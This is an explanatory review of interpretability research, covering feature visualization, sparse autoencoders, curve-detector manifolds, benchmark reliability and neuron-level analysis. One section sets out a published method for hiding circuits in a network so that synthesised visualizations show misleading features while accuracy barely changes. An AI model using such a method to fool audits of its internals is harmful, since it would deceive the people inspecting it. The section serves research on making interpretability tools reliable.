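The evidence supports both labels fairly well. Olah and colleagues found similar units in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, though they call this evidence anecdotal. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, the high-low units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet sit at almost the same relative depth as those in InceptionV1, about 30% of the way through. In AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a ResNet, such units also get their input from a high-frequency group and a low-frequency group. This matters because InceptionV1 passes its signals through a small number of channels just before the detectors,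 which could have produced the two groups by itself.

*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) trained small classifiers to recognise high-low frequency images from a network's activations. The classifiers were most accurate in the middle layers, which agrees with the original finding. But a classifier can combine many units, so its success doesn't show that any single unit is a high-low frequency detector.

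*Zoom In* mentions that some neuroscientists thought high-low frequency detectors might exist in brains. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found something similar in many neurons. One part of the receptive field responds to a fine texture wherever its details fall, and the other responds to a particular coarse pattern.

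According to a preprint of *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), researchers tested pictures of what neurons respond to on the neurons themselves. They showed mice 5,100 photographs, trained a network to predict each neuron's response, and used it to synthesise twenty very different images per neuron, each predicted to produce at least 85% of the neuron's maximum response. The next day, they showed such images to the same mice, and the neurons did respond strongly. The match with InceptionV1 is only partial, because the mouse neurons need a specific coarse pattern, while InceptionV1's low-frequency group responds to coarse patterns in general.

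The set of ten curve detectors may be incomplete. The original study found gaps in the orientations they cover, and researchers have since used sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary from a network's activations, to look for more curve features.

### Can a synthesised picture be wrong?

A deep unit has no weights that one can print as an image, so researchers often synthesise a picture of its preferred input. They start from random noise and change the pixels step by step to raise the unit's response. For a plain filter at a fixed contrast, this procedure would reproduce the filter's picture. The Circuits researchers regard such pictures as causal evidence because every feature in them helped to excite the unit. But the features that excite a unit in a synthetic image may not be the ones that excite it in photographs.

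Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which the two are unrelated. Suppose a unit F in InceptionV1 responds to feathers and a unit D to doughnuts. They added a classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With k as some large number, the other three units of the circuit compute

B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

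A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F, the response to feathers. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D, the response to doughnuts. The search for A's preferred input starts from noise, for which E is already 0, so only changes that make the image more like a doughnut raise A's response. The search therefore produces a picture of a doughnut, even though A doesn't respond to doughnuts in photographs.

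The researchers added a copy of this circuit for each unit in the last layer, which gave every unit the picture of a different unit. They could also turn a unit's picture into the Mona Lisa. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of photographs for which the network's first guess is right, fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. The loss came from errors by the classifier E, which was right 99.49% of the time.

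In a second method, which needs no classifier, the researchers gave a ResNet-50 extra units whose negative bias was so strong that no photograph in the training set activated them. Synthetic images excite units far more strongly than photographs do, so they activated the extra units, which then determined the picture. All 512 units in a layer ended up with nearly the same picture, and accuracy didn't change.

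These experiments show that a picture of this kind doesn't determine how a unit responds to photographs. This is a serious warning for an auditor who receives a network from a company with something to hide. The experiments don't show that ordinary training produces such circuits, and ordinary training doesn't reward a network for making this procedure's pictures misleading.

Geirhos and colleagues synthesised a picture for each class in an unaltered InceptionV1 and compared the activations it caused, layer by layer, with those caused by photographs of the same class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The synthetic pictures scored close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers, which means that the activations for a synthetic cat resembled those for a photographed cat about as little as the activations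 for a photographed pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

They conclude that these pictures don't explain how networks process natural images. That is a fair reading for whole classes, although a strange-looking picture full of cat eyes and whiskers could still correctly show which features the last-layer unit uses. The result is weaker evidence about curve detectors, because the experiment covered only pictures of last-layer units.

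Geirhos and colleagues also prove that one can infer very little about a function from where its maximum and minimum lie. This is true even of a plain filter if each pixel can vary freely from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For example, the filters (−1, 2, −1) and (−5, 0.1, −1) both respond most to the patch (0, 1, 0) and least to (1, 0, 1), so their synthesised pictures are identical. But they respond differently to the patch (1, 1, 0). The first filter gives 1, which is nearer the top of its range (−2 to 2), while the second gives −4.9, which is nearer the bottom of its range (−6 to 0.1). The proof concerns only what is guaranteed, so someone with other knowledge of a unit may still predict its responses well. They recommend using these pictures to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

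### Do people predict better from pictures or from photographs?

Several studies have measured how well people predict a unit's behaviour. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people examples of what excites an InceptionV1 unit and asked which of two new photographs would excite it more. People were right 82% of the time when the examples were synthesised pictures and 92% when they were photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered faster and more confidently with photographs. Experts did no better than other people.

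This comparison somewhat favours photographs, since the examples and the questions both came from the most extreme photographs in the same collection. People may have noticed, for example, that both showed dogs without knowing what about a dog the unit responded to. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore covered part of a photograph with a grey or coloured square in one of two places and asked which version would excite the unit more. People were right 60% of the time without examples and 66% to 68% of the time with them, whether the examples were synthesised pictures or photographs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a similar test with 174 people, in which accuracy depended on both how the pictures were made and the network.

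The largest study is *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), which tested 767 units from nine networks. Photographs helped people more than synthesised pictures did in every network. But people's accuracy depended mostly on easy questions. When the researchers replaced the most extreme photographs in the questions with ones from the 99th percentile of a unit's responses, accuracy fell sharply for people shown photographs as examples and almost to chance for those shown synthesised pictures. People had learned which images produce a unit's strongest responses, but little about its other responses.

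The study also found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit responds and how well people predict its responses. This is further evidence against inferring interpretability from sparsity, as Kim and colleagues did for their atoms. The study left out the first layers because one can supposedly interpret those directly from their filters, so the simplest pictures have not yet been tested this way.

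Newer methods are designed to make the pictures more realistic. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real photographs that excite the unit, instead of maximising the unit's response. People found the results easier to understand. But because the method copies the statistics of selected photographs, its pictures may also include whatever happens to appear with the feature in those photographs.

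### A design that separates weights from computation

None of the tests so far can explain why the filters in the chart experiment responded so much more broadly than the atoms, because the filters and atoms differed both in their weights and in how the computer calculated their responses. A proposed four-cell design, which pairs each set of weights with each method of calculation, could separate the two causes. The table shows which cells existing work has filled.

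| Weights | Plain convolution | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Learned as filters | Kim and colleagues, on charts | Empty |
| Learned as atoms | Paiton and colleagues, on photographs | Kim and colleagues, on charts; Paiton and colleagues, on photographs |

One test is to train the filters and the atoms on the same images, with the same size, number and stride, and scale each to length 1. Each set of weights is then used in both plain convolution and LCA. It is best to whiten the images first, because a filter for raw images differs in shape from the pattern it detects and so would be a poor building block for LCA.

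The units must also be active equally often, since raising a threshold makes almost any unit look more selective. One could run LCA with the atoms, setting λ so that 4% of the coefficients are nonzero, as in the chart experiment, and record how often each atom is active. In plain convolution, each atom would then have its own threshold, set to match its rate in LCA. The same procedure would apply to the filters, with λ adjusted until their average rate is also 4%.

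One could measure how well each unit's weights match patches taken from across the range of its active responses, and do this for every unit rather than a few chosen by eye. Testing the units on drawn lines, dots and edges at several contrasts would show whether a strong response indicates a good match or just high contrast. People could also label a sample of the patches without knowing which unit they came from.

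Suppose the average match for the filters is 0.3 with convolution and 0.5 with competition, while the atoms score 0.4 and 0.6. Competition then adds 0.2 with either set of weights, and using atoms adds 0.1 with either computation. If instead the filters gained nothing from competition while the atoms gained a lot, competition would help only with weights learned for it.

Paiton and colleagues' identical-weights control covers the row for atoms, but their plain units had no threshold, so the activity rates didn't match. Rigamonti and colleagues also ran one dictionary both ways, but they measured how well a classifier did rather than what the units responded to. Filling the empty cell would only require putting already trained filters into LCA's update rule in place of the atoms.

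## Do dictionaries learned from a network's activations avoid the problem?

No, they have the same problem in a different form. To interpret networks, researchers now learn dictionaries from a network's internal activations instead of from pixels, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each SAE unit still has a filter, which determines when it responds, and an atom, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction, and the two can differ. The atom is a list of activations, so it can't be displayed as a picture. People instead label the unit based on the inputs that excite it most, and those inputs can be as misleading as a picture.

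### From pixels to activations

Many researchers hoped to understand networks one neuron at a time. This seemed impossible because some neurons, such as the cat-and-car unit in *Zoom In*, are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic concluded that the neuron isn't a natural unit for people to understand.

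A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or the name of a city in a text. Each feature has its own direction f, which is a particular combination of neurons. If few features are present at once, the activations x are

x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

with most of the coefficients at zero. Sparse coding uses the same equation to rebuild a patch from atoms, so the same methods apply. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trace SAEs back to Olshausen and Field's dictionary for this reason.

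In a language model, x is the list of activations for one token (a word or part of a word). In a convolutional network, it is the list of values of all the activation maps at one position. Dictionaries learned from activations are usually far more overcomplete than those for images. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 73,728 atoms for activations with 2,304 numbers each. That is 32 times as many atoms as numbers, compared with 2.67 times in the chart experiment.

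### A filter and an atom in every unit

An SAE computes its responses z and its reconstruction x̂ in two steps:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Training minimises the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …), the squared error plus a penalty on the responses. Each row of the encoder W is a filter with a threshold set by the bias b, and each column of the decoder D is an atom. The decoder adds the same list of constants, c, to every reconstruction.

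Kim and colleagues' autoencoder for charts had much the same layout as an SAE but no sparsity penalty. The penalty influences which weights an SAE learns, but after training, each unit's response depends only on the input and the unit's own filter and bias. The units don't inhibit one another, unlike atoms in LCA.

As in brain recordings, a unit's filter and atom can differ because the filter may need weights that cancel other features. If the features hardly overlap, there is little to cancel. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an SAE with the true features as both filters and atoms has a reconstruction error of order ε², where ε is the largest overlap between two features. Ignoring constants, that is 0.01 for an overlap of 0.1 and 0.64 for an overlap of 0.8.

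One can also force filters and atoms to match by tying their weights. Bozoukov (2025) does this in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, mainly to reduce the number of units that never respond. But a filter that equals its atom also responds to anything that overlaps with the atom.

Training can also produce an atom that matches no single feature. Tang and colleagues consider two features and two units, where only the unit with the larger response can be active. If the first unit starts out responding more strongly to both features, the second never becomes active and so never learns. The best atom for the first unit is then a weighted average of the two features. If the features are perpendicular and equally common, and excite the unit equally, the atom lies halfway between them and has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. Training can't correct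 this by making small adjustments to the weights.

### The amortisation gap

An SAE amortises sparse coding's search, meaning that it learns an encoder during training and then uses it to code each new input in a single pass. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by using this encoder instead of a full search with the same atoms.

The earlier two-pixel dictionary, with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), shows a gap between a full search and an SAE. Suppose each input is a copy of one atom at any strength. A full search with a small penalty always finds the right atom. For an SAE to do the same, its third unit must output zero for the first two atoms at any strength. Its filter therefore can't have a positive dot product with either of them, because a strong enough input would then exceed any threshold. Its bias can't be positive either, because the unit would then respond to a nearly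 blank input. But the third atom is 0.71 times the first plus 0.71 times the second, so its dot product with the filter can't be positive. So the third unit can never respond to its own atom, however the SAE is trained.

A bias would be enough if every input had the same strength. With weights of (2.41, 2.41) and a bias of −2.41, the third unit gives 0, 0 and 1 for the three atoms at strength 1. But at strength 2, it gives 2.41 for the first atom.

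*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that SAE encoders have an amortisation gap. Closing this gap doesn't necessarily make the units easier to interpret. LCA, for example, had poorer interpretability scores on GPT-2.

### What TopK and matching pursuit add

Some encoders bring back a form of competition. A TopK encoder keeps the k largest responses and sets the rest to zero. In the two-pixel example, using the atoms as filters and k = 1, a copy of the third atom at strength t gives responses of 0.71t, 0.71t and t. The encoder correctly keeps the third response at every strength.

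This competition is cruder than LCA's because it depends only on the size of the responses, not on whether the atoms overlap. With k = 2, the same encoder would also keep one of the other two atoms, though the third already accounts for the whole input. The encoder also drops a faint feature whenever k stronger ones are present, even if it overlaps with none of them. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a batch of inputs as a whole, so some inputs can use more units than others.

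Matching pursuit is closer to LCA. It finds the atom that best matches the input, subtracts that atom's contribution, and compares all the atoms with the remainder. If the input is a copy of the third atom, nothing is left after one round, so the other atoms get zero. For the input (1, 0.5), it picks the third atom with a coefficient of 1.06 and then the first with 0.25. The exact code with the smallest coefficient total uses the same two atoms with coefficients of 0.71 and 0.5. Basic matching pursuit gets these coefficients wrong because it never revises one to allow for atoms it picks later. It also needs a round for each active atom.

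### Missing curve detectors

Without a picture of the atom, saying that an SAE unit "looks like" a curve detector means that its example images show curves. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on five early layers of InceptionV1, the network with the ten known curve detectors. Gorton divided each unit's range of responses into ten equal intervals and sampled images from all of them, rather than viewing only the strongest examples. For curves, Gorton also repeated the test with drawn curves of different orientations and radii.

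Some SAE units closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations between those the known detectors respond to. The network already contained this information, spread across combinations of neurons that nobody had examined.

Gorton also looked at a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE described the neuron mostly with three units, two for single curves and one for the double curve. Gorton suspected the double-curve unit was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. The maximum response of the double-curve unit fell, while those of the single-curve units rose. This fits the suspicion, but it also means that the features an SAE finds depend partly on the choice of penalty.

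The evidence for the gaps is convincing because it comes from direct tests with drawn curves. The broader claim, that SAE units are easier to interpret than neurons, rests on selected examples, and Gorton calls the work a very early report. These SAEs also covered only one of the layer's parallel branches. When Gorton later trained an SAE on the whole layer, no feature lay entirely within that branch, though curve detectors were among the features most concentrated there.

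### Fragments of one manifold

If SAEs can fill the gaps between ten detectors, it isn't clear how many curve detectors there should be. Suppose a network represents a curve's orientation θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle, and a dictionary has N atoms evenly spaced on this circle and uses one at a time. The error is largest for a curve halfway between two atoms, where the dictionary misses sin²(180°/N) of the variance, or 9.5% with ten atoms and 2.4% with twenty. Adding atoms always reduces this error, so there is no right number of them. Two perpendicular directions used together, with positive and negative coefficients, represent every orientation exactly.

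Fel and colleagues therefore group atoms into blocks. Their penalty counts active blocks instead of active atoms, and the coefficients inside an active block can take any values. The overall size of those coefficients gives the strength of the concept, and their proportions show which variant of it is present, such as a curve at a particular orientation. A continuous family of such variants is called a manifold.

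In InceptionV1, a single block of 16 dimensions was active for drawn curves of every orientation, whereas the original neurons and Gorton's SAE units each covered a narrow range. Fel and colleagues conclude that the neurons and SAE units are fragments of one curve manifold. As a curve turned through a full circle, the block's contribution varied in waves. The wave that repeats once per turn carried 59% of the variance, the one that repeats twice carried 18%, and the one that repeats three times carried 12%. The second wave is the same for a curve and its copy turned by 180 degrees. Some curve neurons repeat their response at 180 degrees, and Fel and colleagues say these neurons respond to the second wave. Such a neuron would then have one regular function instead of mixing two unrelated features.

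Another test of the dictionaries used artificial data made by adding up points on circles, spheres and other shapes. Each block explained 93% to 97% of the variance of its shape, compared with 53% for a TopK SAE. The data had exactly the structure that blocks assume, so the result doesn't show that networks have this structure.

Their results on DINOv3, a recent image network, are better evidence. At the same accuracy, blocks described its activations in fewer bits than single atoms did, and blocks of two to four dimensions needed the fewest. Much of the saving comes from using fewer bits to identify the active units. Identifying 32 active atoms out of 32,768 takes about 362 bits, while identifying 8 active blocks of four atoms out of 8,192 takes about 89. This saving would be useless if the concepts didn't fit into the blocks. Even when a block could use 16 dimensions, it used about three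 on average.

The block may also explain why a small rotation can move activity from one SAE unit to the next, much as a small shift of a line moves activity between atoms in LCA. Within a block, the coefficients can instead change smoothly.

### Do trained dictionaries beat partly random ones?

Korznikov and colleagues tested how well SAEs find known features. They built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four types of SAE with the correct number of units and sparsity.

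When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none. The failure is therefore avoidable. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active units.

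A unit can respond at the wrong times even if its atom has been recovered. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1. With 20 active features of strength 1, these overlaps add a random disturbance of about 0.1 × √20 ≈ 0.45 to each dot product. By chance, about 40 of the 3,180 absent features would get a dot product above 1. That is twice as many as are present, so the largest dot products would often belong to the wrong features, even if the filters equal the true features.

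Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs whose training was restricted, mostly on the small model Gemma-2-2B. In one restricted version, the atoms started as random directions and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those starting directions. The table compares this version's scores with those of the fully trained SAEs.

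| Test | Fully trained | Atoms kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one unit | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the interpretability score, one language model described a unit from up to 15 of the texts that activated it most strongly. A second model used the description to sort 100 new texts into those that activate the unit and those that don't, so guessing would score 0.5. In the editing test, the researchers swapped SAE responses so that, for example, the model would place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French.

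Atoms restricted to stay near their random starting points could still learn a great deal. An atom with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

When the researchers froze the atoms completely, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. Yet at one sparsity setting, the best single unit predicted concepts as well as the best one in a trained SAE, and both scored 0.70. This is possible because the test uses only the units' responses, which come from the filters, and the filters could still learn. The interpretability test doesn't use the atoms either. When the researchers froze the filters instead, only about 30% of units scored above 0.7 for interpretability. A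 good label for an SAE unit can therefore describe its filter well but give little information about its atom.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. That seems right, because the fully frozen versions did clearly worse on two of the tests.

### How reliable are the benchmarks?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six scores from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, including how much a score changes when the same SAE is tested again with different random choices. To be reliable, a difference between two single runs has to exceed 0.016 for interpretability and 0.035 for predicting a concept from one unit. If the same noise applied to the experiment with partly random atoms, its gap of 0.03 in interpretability would be real but small, and its gap of 0.03 in prediction could be chance.

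Two of the six scores had a more basic flaw. Both measure the effect of switching off the units most closely linked to a concept. In some settings, both fell as training continued, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin also built a perfect SAE for artificial data with known features, and it ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on one of the two scores.

Predicting concepts from a few units was more informative. On the artificial data, SAEs whose atoms were closer to the true features generally scored higher. But when the test could use 16 units, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, while the average similarity of their atoms to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so a high score doesn't show that the atoms match the true features. The most reliable score came from a version with 113 data sets instead of 5, though similar SAEs were still hard to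 tell apart.

Chanin also cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained from different random starts share only about 30% of their features. If so, a researcher who studies one SAE may be describing features that another SAE for the same network wouldn't contain.

### The case for reading neurons directly

Doubts about SAEs have revived interest in the neurons that SAEs were meant to replace. In language models, most of this work studies the hidden neurons of the MLP layers, which process each token separately. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that these neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and used them to trace which parts of a model cause an output.

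In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These estimates count each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. Cammarata led the original curve detector study and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire.

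The essay also revisits InceptionV1. Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, and many, including Cammarata, blamed superposition. Cammarata now blames weak tools and faults in the network's design. In an improved version of the same size, trained on the same data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated concepts.

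According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that an InceptionV1 neuron labelled as responding to both cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both. If so, the neuron detects one simple feature, and "cats and cars" was a poor label for it. Drawings of V shapes without a cat or a car could test this, as drawings of curves did for curve detectors.

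The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker responses include other voyages and steam engines. One reader might count that as one job and another as three. The essay acknowledges this and calls its main claim a working hypothesis. Among the sceptics quoted in the same article, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work inside.

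Measurements by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, support the essay. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero for each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom resembles the text that activates a particular neuron.

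A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The result is better evidence than sorting texts because the predicted activations have to work inside the model. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Their figure for sparsity comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured what share of their neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Explaining a prediction neuron by neuron therefore means examining far more neurons in the largest model.

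### What a neuron adds

An MLP neuron, like an SAE unit, applies weights to its input and adds a fixed vector to the model's running state. The weights act as a filter and the vector as an atom. Most neuron labels are based on the texts that activate the neuron, so they describe only the filter.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also examines what neurons add. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper, although these inputs have little in common. An automatically generated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John".

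A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could still contribute different things on different occasions. Facts are also still spread across neurons, so making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them, though most of these represent something related to the fact.

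In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers chose neurons by both what activates them and what they add, then used them to detect harmful text and steer a model's behaviour. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, which relies on what a neuron adds, they worked about as well as trained methods.
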